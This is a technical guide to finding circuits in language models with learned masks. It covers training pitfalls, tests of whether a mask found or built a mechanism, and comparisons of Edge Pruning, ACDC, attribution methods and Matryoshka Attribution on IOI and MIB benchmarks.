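where η is the learning rate. With epsilon at 10⁻⁸, as in Edge Pruning, a gradient of 0.1 and a gradient of 0.00001 both move a switch by practically the full learning rate. With epsilon at 0.01, the first moves it by 91% of the learning rate and the second by 0.1%.

This matters most when a mask has a separate switch for every neuron at every token, since most of these switches have almost no effect on the output. With a tiny epsilon, Adam moves them as far as the important switches, even though their gradients are weak and noisy. Arora and colleagues found that masks on whole components needed only a suitable learning rate, and a wide range of rates worked. For finer masks they also raised epsilon to 0.01, reasoning that Adam otherwise ignores the size of the gradient and may need more data to learn the same ranking.

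### Signs, causes and remedies

| Sign | Likely cause | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The soft mask works but the rounded one doesn't | Several parts share a job at intermediate values | Measure the loss at several thresholds | Penalise intermediate values, or use UGS |
| Training loss differs from the fixed mask's loss | Noise opens and closes switches during training | Run the fixed mask at regular intervals | Train longer, or use deterministic switches |
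| The loss rises with the penalty and never recovers | Closed switches get no gradient | Set the penalty to zero and continue training | Straight-through clamp, limits on parameters, or a later penalty |
| Sparsity levels off while the target rises | Useless components have too many separate edges | Count the edges left on each component | Add node switches, or a penalty on nearly empty components |
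| Almost every switch closes within a few steps | The penalty grows faster than the mask can respond | Plot the multipliers and the sparsity together | Use more steps, a slower target and lower learning rates |
| The mask is empty from early on | Penalty too strong, or nothing to find | Repeat with a much weaker penalty | Lower the penalty, or reconsider the target |
| The circuit's output equals the counterfactual run's | No kept path joins input and output | Search from both ends | Lower the threshold, or remove disconnected edges during training |
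| Good results on training prompts, poor ones elsewhere | Too few prompts or templates | Test on templates that training never used | Add templates and vary the order of names |
| The KL divergence is above zero with every switch open | Dropout is on, or the code has a bug | Run the full model twice and compare | Turn dropout off |
| Parameters stay near their starting value | The learning rate is too low | Plot a histogram of the parameters | Try rates between 0.01 and 1 |
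| A very fine mask learns slowly and ranks parts poorly | Adam ignores the size of the gradients | Compare runs with different values of epsilon | Raise epsilon to about 0.01 |

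## Testing whether the mask found a mechanism or built one

A mask can train without any of these failures and still misrepresent how the model works. Training searches a vast number of subsets of the model's parts for one that performs well, and choosing a subset is itself a way of learning from data. The resulting circuit may do the task because the full model uses the same mechanism, or because the search put together a combination that happens to work.

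### Masks on untrained networks

The strongest evidence that a mask search can build a mechanism comes from networks with random weights. These networks have no mechanism to find, so anything a masked version can do must come from the choice of mask.

In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) froze small image classifiers at their random starting weights and trained one switch per weight to produce correct labels. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the masked network got 95.3% of test images right, compared with 10% for guessing. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) did the same with ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs. Their method scores every weight, keeps the highest-scoring 30% in each layer, and updates the scores with a straight-through estimator.

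| Images | Network | Masked, ordinary random weights | Masked, best variant | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | 95.3% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Six convolutional layers | 65.3% | 76.5% | 78.3% |
| ImageNet | Wide ResNet-50 | 67.95% | 73.3% | 78.1% |

In the best variant, the weights in a layer differ only in sign. Zhou and colleagues also scaled up the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones. The ImageNet subnetwork, with 20.6 million random weights, is as accurate as a trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million.

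Zhou and colleagues argue that masking is a form of training. A mask changes weights by setting them to zero, and a good mask mostly does this to weights that ordinary training would also have moved towards zero. To test the idea, they pruned networks and retrained the remaining weights. The networks did better with the removed weights fixed at zero than at their starting values. Zeroing only the removed weights that had shrunk during earlier training worked as well or better. Some of the learned masks also overfitted their training images, as trained weights do.

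Ramanujan and colleagues give an informal reason to expect such subnetworks. Let *q* be the chance that a given subnetwork resembles a good trained network. The chance that none of *S* subnetworks does is roughly $(1-q)^S$. If *q* is one in a billion and there are ten billion subnetworks, the chance that none does is about 0.00005. The estimate treats the subnetworks as independent, which they aren't, but Malach, Yehudai and colleagues proved a rigorous version in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020). For any target network with bounded weights, a sufficiently wide random network of twice the depth will very probably contain a subnetwork with nearly the same output. The required width grows only polynomially with the size of the target.

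### How far this applies to circuits

Most circuit masks involve far fewer choices than a mask over Wide ResNet-50's weights. Specifying which 30% of that network's 69 million weights to pick takes about 60 million bits. Specifying 1% of GPT-2 Small's edges takes about 2,600 bits, and a mask over its heads and MLP blocks takes at most 156. Malach and colleagues also proved that, for networks with one hidden layer, removing whole neurons is much less powerful than removing individual weights.

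Sparsity also makes it harder for a mask to build a mechanism. On CIFAR-10, Ramanujan and colleagues got their best results when they kept 30% to 70% of the random weights, where there are the most subsets to choose from. Accuracy was worst near either extreme. Circuit masks often keep less than 5% of the edges, so an edge mask on a random transformer would probably score poorly. Cao and colleagues' neuron masks did much worse at parsing when BERT's encoder was random. Masks on individual weights deserve more suspicion, since DiscoGP's weight masks reached 57.6% on a random speech network.

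However, circuit researchers mask trained models, whose parts already do useful things. GPT-2 already has several heads that copy names, so a mask doesn't have to create one. It only has to connect existing parts in a way that gives the right answer. A mask of 2,600 bits can't store a large table of answers, but it can easily specify a new route through a few dozen heads. So the main risk with an edge mask is that it combines real components in a way the model doesn't.

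### Different circuits from different runs

If the model had one mechanism and the search reliably found it, repeated runs should give the same circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with 12 random seeds and got equally faithful circuits that shared only 50% to 70% of their combined edges. That is far more than the roughly 1% expected of random circuits at 98% sparsity. But at 60% overlap, two circuits of equal size share three quarters of their edges, and the remaining quarter of each depends on the seed.

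*All Circuits Lead to Rome* set out to make the circuits differ as much as possible. It first trains a circuit with DiscoGP's loss, then trains another with an added penalty on reusing edges:

$$\lambda_o \cdot \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

Here *R* is the set of edges already used, |*E*| is the number of edges in the model, and $\sigma(l_e)$ is the probability that the new circuit keeps edge *e*. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. With all other edges set to zero, both chose the right name every time, but they shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. On eight other tasks or groups of tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%.

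The paper calls an overlap of 4.1% close to chance, but two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges, less than half as many as these two do. The 4.1% figure is also an extreme case, since two IOI circuits trained from different seeds without the penalty had an overlap of 18.5%.

The paper's complement test casts doubt on its claim that both circuits are active whenever the model runs normally. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, but the model's accuracy falls to 46%. If the second circuit were an independent mechanism, the model should still be able to do the task. Either both circuits depend on some of the 96 edges they share, or the second one works only when the rest of the model is ablated.

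The paper then trained 20 IOI circuits with different seeds alone and 20 with the penalty. As circuits accumulate, the number of edges common to all of them can only fall, and the number in at least one can only rise:

| Circuits so far | In all, seeds alone | In at least one, seeds alone | In all, with penalty | In at least one, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 897 | 897 | 918 | 918 |
| 2 | 292 | 1,576 | 213 | 1,654 |
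| 5 | 64 | 3,089 | 41 | 3,399 |
| 10 | 32 | 4,752 | 25 | 4,856 |
| 20 | 20 | 6,560 | 11 | 7,382 |

The 20 circuits trained with the penalty average 99.6% accuracy. The paper's evidence against a common core is the shrinking intersection, but 20 random circuits of the same sizes would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them. The random circuits would together cover about 14,000 edges, roughly twice as many as the trained ones do, so the search clearly selects some edges more often than chance, even with a penalty for reusing them.

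### A circuit with three edges

The edges that the IOI circuits share can do most of the task by themselves. When *All Circuits Lead to Rome* kept only the 11 edges common to all of them, accuracy was still over 90%. An exhaustive search within those 11 then found a circuit of just three edges with 86.7% accuracy. They form a single chain:

1. from the input to the first MLP block;
2. from that block to the value input of head 7 in layer 10;
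3. from that head to the output.

The three-edge circuit looks more like something the search built than the model's own method. Wang and colleagues list this head among those that normally make the right name less likely. In the circuit, nothing reaches the head's query and key inputs, so it attends equally to every token so far and can't single out a name. If it lowers the score of each name it attends to, it lowers "John" twice and "Mary" only once, which leaves "Mary" ahead. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but if it is right, the circuit gets the answer by counting names.

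The paper tests whether the three edges are indispensable. Deleting them from the IOI circuits lowered average accuracy to 52.3%, and when the researchers excluded them from the start, DiscoGP couldn't find a circuit that scored above 80%. It found good circuits only after the researchers split the prompts by the order of the names. The paper concludes that the model can do without these edges. However, once the order is fixed, a circuit can succeed just by copying the name in a particular position, so the alternative circuits may be doing an easier task.

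In the full model, removing any one of the three edges left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. This is puzzling, since removing one link should break a chain as thoroughly as removing two. The 31% accuracy is also well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the damaged model must be biased toward the wrong name. The paper doesn't explain either result.

### The argument from counting

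*All Circuits Lead to Rome* uses a pigeonhole proof to explain why different circuits can work equally well. The proof assumes that each edge in a circuit adds a fixed amount to the output on each prompt, whatever the other edges do. It then rounds the outputs to a grid. If there are more possible circuits than grid points, some circuits must share a point and therefore give nearly the same outputs. If enough circuits share a point, two of them must also have few edges in common.

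Applying this proof to GPT-2 has two problems. First, the proof counts one edge per head or MLP block, or 156 in GPT-2 Small, so there are at most $2^{156}$ circuits. With 156 prompts and only two distinguishable outputs for each, there are also $2^{156}$ grid points, so two circuits are no longer guaranteed to share one. Using all 32,491 edges would raise this limit, but the paper doesn't check whether its conditions hold for any real model. Second, two circuits on the same grid point have similar outputs, but both could differ from the full model's. The proof rules this out by assuming that circuits stay close to the model's output.

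Even if the argument worked, it would support the worry that masks build circuits more than it would support the paper's own conclusion. Like Ramanujan and colleagues' estimate, it relies on the large number of subsets. It doesn't use anything the model learned in training, so it can't show that the model contains several mechanisms for the task.

### When two circuits are equally valid

Some networks have more than one valid circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. The network has one input *X*, either 0 or 1, and two internal nodes, A and B, that each copy it. An OR gate combines the two nodes, so the output always equals *X*.

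Setting B to zero leaves the output equal to A, which equals *X*. The circuit {A} is therefore perfectly faithful, and so are {B} and {A, B}. Requiring the smallest circuit rules out {A, B}, but the choice between {A} and {B} is arbitrary because they play identical roles. A learned mask would keep one or the other depending on the random seed.

Forcing one node to a value it wouldn't normally have separates the candidates. In both rows below, *X* is 0:

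| Intervention | Full network | Circuit {A} | Circuit {B} | Circuit {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only {A, B} predicts the network's response in both cases. The smaller circuits each show one way to produce the output, but neither accounts for everything that affects it. When no available intervention can distinguish the candidates, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them. Knowing which interventions to try is much harder in a large model, where one pathway may back up another only on certain prompts.

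### Different circuits, one mechanism

Circuits with different edges may still perform the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this with a copying task. The model reads a sequence of unrelated words, sees the first five again, and must supply the word that followed them. The researchers used ACDC to find 75 circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They varied only how common the words were in the models' training data.

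Circuits for common and rare words differed, but so did circuits from repeated runs on words of similar frequency. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 between circuits from the same frequency band and 0.366 between circuits from different bands. The researchers then started with the edges found in every band and added those found in only one. The added edges improved accuracy on other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own band, so they weren't specialised for common or rare words. Adding the same number of random edges hardly helped. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy.

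To check that these tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer, depending on a cue. Direct ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules, and the circuits for those models differed both in their edges and in what they could do.

This is good evidence that ordinary variation between runs doesn't imply several mechanisms. It is weaker evidence about circuits that a penalty has forced apart, because the circuits here came from greedy search and their overlaps ranged from about 0.37 to 0.79, far above 4.1%. Still, the IOI circuits also share a small core that accounts for most of their performance, though that core may itself be a shortcut that the full model doesn't rely on.

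In their work on Edge Pruning, Bhaskar and colleagues found that edges important to the full model are also important to the circuit. This would be surprising if the mask had assembled an unrelated mechanism. But to rule out a built circuit, we would also need to show that the edges the circuit depends on matter in the full model. Removing edges from the full model one at a time can't settle this either, because the model may have a backup for an edge it normally uses, as with A and B.

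### Tests to run

No single test can separate a found mechanism from a built one, but these tests rule out different ways of being misled:

| Test | What passing shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Train the same mask on copies of the model with random weights; they should do much worse | The result depends on what the model learned | Whether the model combines its parts in the same way |
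| Train on shuffled answers; the mask should fail to fit them | The mask can't simply memorise its prompts | Whether it can build a short general rule |
| Remove the circuit; this should do more harm than removing random edges | The model needs something in the circuit | Which edges it needs, and what they do |
| Repeat with several seeds; the same edges should return | The edges don't depend on the starting point | Whether every run finds the same shortcut |
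| Penalise or ban the circuit's edges; no equally good alternative should appear | This search can't easily replace them | Whether another method could |
| Test on unseen templates; performance should hold | The circuit hasn't just fitted the training templates | Whether the full model uses the same rule |
| Change single edges in the full model; the circuit should predict the effects | The circuit describes how the model responds to those changes | What happens when several edges change together |

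For the random-weight control, the target needs some care. If each mask has to match its own network's output, a mask on a random network may score well by reproducing meaningless output. Every copy should instead learn the trained model's answers. It helps to include a version that keeps the trained embeddings, as Cao and colleagues did. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a significance test:

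$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as well}}{1 + \text{number of random copies}}$$

With 20 randomised copies, the lowest possible *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048. Using 20 copies adds about 15 hours of training for Edge Pruning on GPT-2 Small. The paper applies the test to probes but not to circuits. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but they did not do significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies at any layer.

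For shuffled answers on IOI, the user can randomly mark one of the two names as correct for each training prompt. Accuracy must be measured on those same prompts, because random answers on new prompts can't be predicted. A more demanding version always marks the repeated name as correct. If a mask can make the model output the repeated name ("John") as reliably as the real answer ("Mary"), a high score on the real task is weak evidence of what the model normally does.

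Training masks with several seeds also helps clean up a circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, keeping only the edges that most runs selected raised accuracy by about five percentage points. The test must let only the selected edges carry their original activations. In the paper's tests, letting every component in a circuit send its output everywhere raised measured accuracy by as much as 85 points, which hid the differences between circuits.

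A forced-alternative run is more informative when it succeeds, because the user then has two circuits that do the task and can look for prompts on which they give different outputs. If the full model's outputs consistently match those of one circuit, that circuit is the better description. This works best with prompts unlike the training ones. For IOI, a prompt that mentions "Mary" three times and "John" twice would help to reveal a circuit that only counts names.

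Interventions in the full model should change the activation an edge carries as well as remove the edge. In the OR-gate example, removing A changes nothing, and only setting it to 1 shows that it matters. The equivalent for an edge in a language model is a counterfactual activation. The user should write down the circuit's predictions before running the full model, and should also intervene on some edges outside the circuit, which should have little effect.

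## Choosing between learned masks, greedy search and attribution

The two main alternatives to learned masks are greedy search with ACDC, which tests edges one at a time, and attribution, which estimates every edge's effect from gradients. Since 2023, each of the three methods has performed best in at least one comparison. The results conflict partly because researchers let the methods remove different parts of the network and scored the circuits differently.

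### ACDC against node masks

When Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC in 2023, they compared it with subnetwork probing. They changed subnetwork probing's training target and what replaces removed parts, and dropped the output layer that it trains along with the mask. They also adapted an older method that ranks components by a gradient-based importance score.

Five of the tasks in Conmy and colleagues' study had a reference circuit. Researchers had worked out three of these circuits by hand, and the other two came from Tracr programs. For each method, the team varied the setting that controls circuit size and recorded the share of reference edges and the share of all other edges that the method kept. Plotting one share against the other gives a curve, and the area under it (AUC) is 1 for a perfect method and about 0.5 for random choice. ACDC had the highest AUC on IOI, Greater-Than and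 the list-reversing program, but not on the docstring task or the letter-counting program.

This comparison put subnetwork probing at a disadvantage, because its masks removed whole nodes while the score counted edges. Suppose the true circuit is a chain of ten components with nine edges. A node mask that keeps exactly those ten components also keeps every connection between them. If each pair has one possible edge, the mask keeps 45 edges, and 36 of them count as mistakes. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that scoring nodes would suit the other methods better, and report that version in an appendix.

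The reference circuits are also uncertain. Conmy and colleagues expect manually found circuits, such as the 1,041-edge IOI circuit, to include some unnecessary edges and miss some important ones. They therefore ran a test that needs no reference circuit. The task was to complete a repeated sequence, such as continuing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". Above 20 edges, ACDC gave all the best trade-offs between KL divergence and number of edges, though its lead was slight.

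Conmy and colleagues also conclude that subnetwork probing, a learned-mask method, is somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist. They repeated the search on control networks whose weights they had reset. All the methods did much better on the trained network, but subnetwork probing could also lower the KL divergence on the reset ones, especially when it replaced removed parts with zeros.

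### Edge masks against ACDC and EAP

Bhaskar and colleagues removed the mismatch between nodes and edges by masking edges directly. They compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and plain edge attribution patching (EAP) on IOI in GPT-2 Small. All the circuits had about 96.6% sparsity, or roughly 1,100 edges, and every run used one H100 GPU:

| Method | KL, 200 prompts | Time | KL, 400 prompts | Time | KL, 100,000 prompts | Time |
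|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | 0.88 | 40,759 s | not run | not run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.66 | 43 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.22 | 2,931 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

ACDC's running time grows in proportion to the number of prompts, so 100,000 prompts would take over three months. Edge Pruning's running time hardly changes with the number of prompts, because it trains for the same number of steps regardless.

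With 200 prompts, EAP was about 130 times faster than Edge Pruning. With 100,000 prompts, Edge Pruning finished in a quarter of the time EAP took, but this is weak evidence that it is the faster method. EAP's circuits didn't improve with more prompts, so there was no reason to give it 100,000. EAP also took about 0.12 seconds per prompt pair, compared with 0.03 for Edge Pruning, even though attribution needs no more computation per pair. The difference probably comes from the implementation, such as the batch size.

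The difference in KL divergence is large, but it was measured at a circuit size where ACDC and EAP had already failed, with both doing worse than the 0.69 that comes from choosing between the two names at random. It is fairer to compare the circuit sizes at which the methods are equally faithful. Edge Pruning's circuit with about 390 edges (98.8% sparsity) was as faithful as ACDC's with about 1,040 (96.8% sparsity).

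The methods performed more similarly on easier tasks. With a single IOI template, or when the model only had to choose between "he" and "she", Edge Pruning had a slight advantage, and only at high sparsity. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that ACDC's one-at-a-time tests and EAP's linear estimates are good enough for simple tasks.

They didn't test EAP-IG, an improved version of EAP that appeared at about the same time. They also left out other learned masks because Conmy and colleagues had found them much worse than ACDC. That finding came from comparing node masks with edge search, so it didn't justify leaving out other edge masks.

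When Li and Janson tested Uniform Gradient Sampling (UGS), they also tested another edge mask, based on the hard concrete distribution. On IOI, UGS found a circuit with 385 edges and a KL divergence of 0.22. The smallest ACDC circuit with a similar divergence had about 800 edges, so UGS needed 52% fewer. Among circuits of similar size, UGS's divergence was 48% lower than ACDC's. UGS gave the best trade-off between size and divergence on both IOI and Greater-Than, with each of the four replacements they tried.

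These experiments used only one model and two tasks, and the people who ran them had designed the winning method. Their ACDC results also differ greatly from those of Bhaskar and colleagues on the same model and nominally the same task. ACDC reached a KL divergence of about 0.22 with 800 edges in one paper and 0.92 with 1,100 edges in the other. The prompts and counterfactuals differed, so scores from the two papers can't be combined into one ranking. Still, both papers found that edge masks needed fewer than half as many edges as ACDC for similar faithfulness.

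### Testing on a known circuit

A method can reach a low KL divergence without finding the edges the model uses. In MIB, Mueller and colleagues test whether methods find the right edges in an InterpBench model, the small network that they trained to contain a known IOI circuit. EAP's AUC on this model is 0.73 to 0.78, which means that it ranks a random edge from the circuit below a random edge from outside it about a quarter of the time.

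Edge Pruning recovered its two Tracr circuits perfectly, but they came from different and probably easier models. A network that is trained to implement a prescribed circuit may also be easier to analyse than one that developed its own.

### MIB's two scores

The rest of MIB's circuit track has 12 combinations of ordinary language models and tasks. The models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B, and the tasks include IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions.

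Each method gets two scores. Its CPR is higher when its circuits do the task well, and its CMD is closer to zero, the best score, when its circuits match the model. A method whose circuits all had a faithfulness of 1.5 would have a CPR of 1.5 and a CMD of 0.5.

Measured by CMD, EAP-IG was the best method on average, and edge circuits did better than node circuits. UGS was close to EAP-IG where both had results, but Arora and colleagues list UGS scores for only three of the 12 combinations, all on the two smallest models, probably because of memory limits.

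These results can be consistent with Edge Pruning's large lead over EAP, because CMD depends mostly on large circuits, while Bhaskar and colleagues tested circuits with only 3.4% of the edges. A method whose circuits failed completely up to that size and matched the model perfectly above it would have a CMD of 0.034, close to plain EAP's almost perfect 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2 Small. Attribution can therefore do very well on MIB and still be a poor way to find a circuit small enough to study.

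### Why integrated gradients closed much of the gap

Plain EAP measures gradients only on the original prompt, where the model is often so sure of its answer that a small change makes no difference. Suppose the task score depends on the blend *t* of the two prompts as

$$s(t) = 1 - (1-t)^4$$

where *t* = 0 is the counterfactual prompt and *t* = 1 the original. Going from one prompt to the other changes the score by 1, but the slope at *t* = 1 is zero, so plain attribution would find no effect. Integrated gradients, the method behind EAP-IG, averages the slope over several blends. With five evenly spaced blends the estimate is 0.64, with ten it is 0.81, and with more it approaches the correct value of 1.

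Arora and colleagues measured how much this helps when ranking whole heads and MLP blocks. The table gives CPR on MIB's validation prompts, where a random ranking scores about 0.25:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 Small | Average of 12 combinations | Backward passes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient on the original prompt only | 0.25 | 0.46 | 100–1,000 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 blends | 1.29 | 0.82 | 500–5,000 |
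| Integrated gradients, 10 blends | 1.54 | 1.30 | 1,000–10,000 |
| One random blend per prompt pair | 1.54 | 1.31 | 100–1,000 |
| Hard concrete mask | 1.15 | 1.35 | 3,000 |
| Sigmoid mask with L1 penalty | 1.72 | 1.48 | 3,000 |

With a single gradient, attribution's ranking for IOI was no better than random. Using ten blends made attribution nearly as good as the hard concrete mask on average, and using thirty brought no further improvement. Choosing one blend at random for each prompt pair worked as well as using ten, because the average over many pairs covers the whole range of blends, and it took a tenth of the computation.

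Blending also helps with components that back each other up. If A and B can each supply a signal that later components need, plain attribution may give both a score near zero. When a blend weakens both at once, the signal is no longer strong enough, and both get larger scores.

This may be why integrated gradients can do better than exact measurements. Arora and colleagues also removed each node individually and measured the actual effect, which took 63,000 to 144,000 forward passes per task. The resulting rankings had a lower average CPR than those from integrated gradients with ten blends.

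If components A and B are interchangeable, attribution still gives them the same score, so the circuit includes both or neither. A learned mask can keep one and drop the other, which is one reason masks should keep an advantage for very small circuits.

### Combining methods

Arad and colleagues report that three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track of a 2025 competition based on MIB. The teams improved on earlier results by combining methods and by using regularisation, which discourages a method from fitting noise in its data.

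In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of combining methods. In parallel ensembling, they scored every edge with several methods and merged the scores using a simple rule, such as taking the average, minimum or maximum. In sequential ensembling, one method builds on another's results.

The merging rule can change which edges survive. Suppose two methods give one edge scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and give another edge 0.5 and 0.5. Averaging ranks the two edges equally. Taking the maximum favours the first edge, which helps if one method tends to miss backup components. Taking the minimum favours the second, which helps if each method makes false discoveries that the other doesn't. The scores must be on the same scale before merging, or the method with the larger numbers dominates.

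The most useful combination for learned masks is to run attribution first and then train the mask on the edges that look promising. Bhaskar and colleagues suggested this to save time, and Gu and colleagues' version nearly halved Edge Pruning's running time on IOI.

The main risk is that attribution discards an edge that the circuit needs. In tests by Bhaskar and colleagues, keeping only EAP's top 3.4% of edges gave a KL divergence of 3.47, so a filter that strict would ruin the search. It makes sense to keep many more edges than the final circuit will have, and to measure the filtered network's KL divergence before training. If it is high, the filter has probably removed something important. Using the attribution scores only as starting values for the switches is safer, because training can still restore an edge that attribution scored too low.

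### Matryoshka Attribution and scores far above 1

Matryoshka Attribution, which learns a single ranking for all circuit sizes, was first on MIB's public leaderboard when Arora and colleagues published it in September 2026. Its average CPR on the secret test set was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It beat the runner-up on every combination of model and task, by 46% to 343%.

Their edge-level results on the validation prompts show how the methods compare:

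| Method | IOI, GPT-2 Small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | IOI, Gemma 2 | Average of 12 combinations | Backward passes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 2.02 | 1.64 | 1.15 | 3.12 | 1.56 | 500–5,000 |
| UGS | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.08 | – | – | 7,000–114,000 |
| Edge Pruning | 3.17 | 2.21 | 3.44 | 1.24 | 2.53 | 5,000 |
| Matryoshka | 10.59 | 4.03 | 7.24 | 4.90 | 6.59 | 5,000 |

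A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit's logit difference equals the full model's, so a CPR of 10.59 means the circuits' logit differences average more than ten times the model's. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.56 on IOI and the empty circuit has 0. The full model then assigns "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John". At the circuits' average logit difference, "Mary" would be more than ten quadrillion times as likely as "John".

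A circuit can exceed the model like this because it leaves out the parts that work against the right answer. Arora and colleagues trained Matryoshka to maximize the logit difference, which also raises CPR, so its ranking puts helpful edges first and harmful ones last. UGS instead trains its masks to match the model's output. Its scores near 1 are therefore expected, although they put it last on GPT-2 Small and Qwen in the table.

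By CMD, the order would be very different. The average distance from 1 can't be smaller than the distance of the average from 1, so a CPR of 5.6 implies a CMD of at least 4.6. A random ranking would have a lower, and so better, CMD of about 0.75, because its faithfulness stays near zero until the circuit contains half of the model and then rises to 1. The leaderboard result shows that Matryoshka is very good at finding edges that raise the right answer's score, but not that its circuits describe the model well. For that, a user would have to train the ranking with a different loss, such as the KL divergence, which the method allows.

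Arora and colleagues propose compactness as a measure because of CPR's flaws. Matryoshka's lead mostly disappears on this measure. It does better than integrated gradients or slightly worse, depending on which parts the circuit consists of. It pulls ahead if small circuit sizes are drawn more often during training.

Compactness counts how often the right answer scores above the counterfactual one, so very large logit differences don't raise the score further. But it doesn't detect changes too small to alter the answer, and a circuit that corrects the model's mistakes can still score higher than one that reproduces them. Neither CPR nor compactness can replace CMD or the KL divergence for explaining the model's behaviour.

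The comparison with other masks also needs care, because the Edge Pruning scores come from masks trained for one sparsity, which Arora and colleagues used to rank edges at every size. When they trained conventional node masks separately for many sizes, Matryoshka's lead in CPR fell to 0.21, on an average CPR of about 2.1. The roughly 50-fold reduction in computation is therefore a stronger argument for Matryoshka on nodes than the difference in scores.

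Another of their tests measures the effect of training more directly. Without learning, Matryoshka amounts to a form of attribution, and it averaged 1.33 on nodes. Learning raised the average to 2.06 with the same 500 backward passes. The difference comes from updating the mask during training, so that each new gradient reflects which parts already rank highly.

Edge Pruning's scores are less consistent than its average suggests. It beat EAP-IG on nine of the 12 combinations but lost on all three that used Gemma 2. Running attribution as a check is therefore worthwhile with a new model, even if the plan is to train a mask.

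### Which method to use

Attribution with integrated gradients is a sensible starting point because it takes minutes and gives circuits of every size. If a circuit small enough for people to study is also faithful enough, a learned mask may be unnecessary. Otherwise, learning a mask is worth the extra time.

ACDC is now hard to recommend for searching a whole language model, but it is still useful on small graphs. It needs no learning rate or penalty schedule, and it decides whether to keep each edge by measuring the effect of removing it. It could also trim a circuit that a mask has found, since testing 400 edges takes far less time than testing 32,491.

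The times in the table are for edges in GPT-2 Small on IOI. The times for ACDC, plain EAP and Edge Pruning come from the runs with 200 prompts.

| Method | Cost | Memory | Runs for a curve of ten sizes | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 5.2 hours | Low, since it needs no backpropagation | About ten, one per threshold | Small models, or trimming a circuit that another method found |
| Plain EAP | 21 seconds | Moderate | One | A quick first filter |
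| EAP-IG | Several times the cost of plain EAP | Moderate | One | A first look at a task, or large models |
| Edge Pruning or UGS | 46 minutes for Edge Pruning | High: 33 GB for Edge Pruning | Ten, one per size | One small circuit for close study |
| Attribution, then Edge Pruning | 26 minutes in the test by Gu and colleagues | High, unless the filter removes whole components | One attribution run and ten masks | The same, with less training time |
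| Matryoshka Attribution | 5,000 backward passes | Probably similar to other edge masks | One | Comparing many sizes, with a loss that suits the question |
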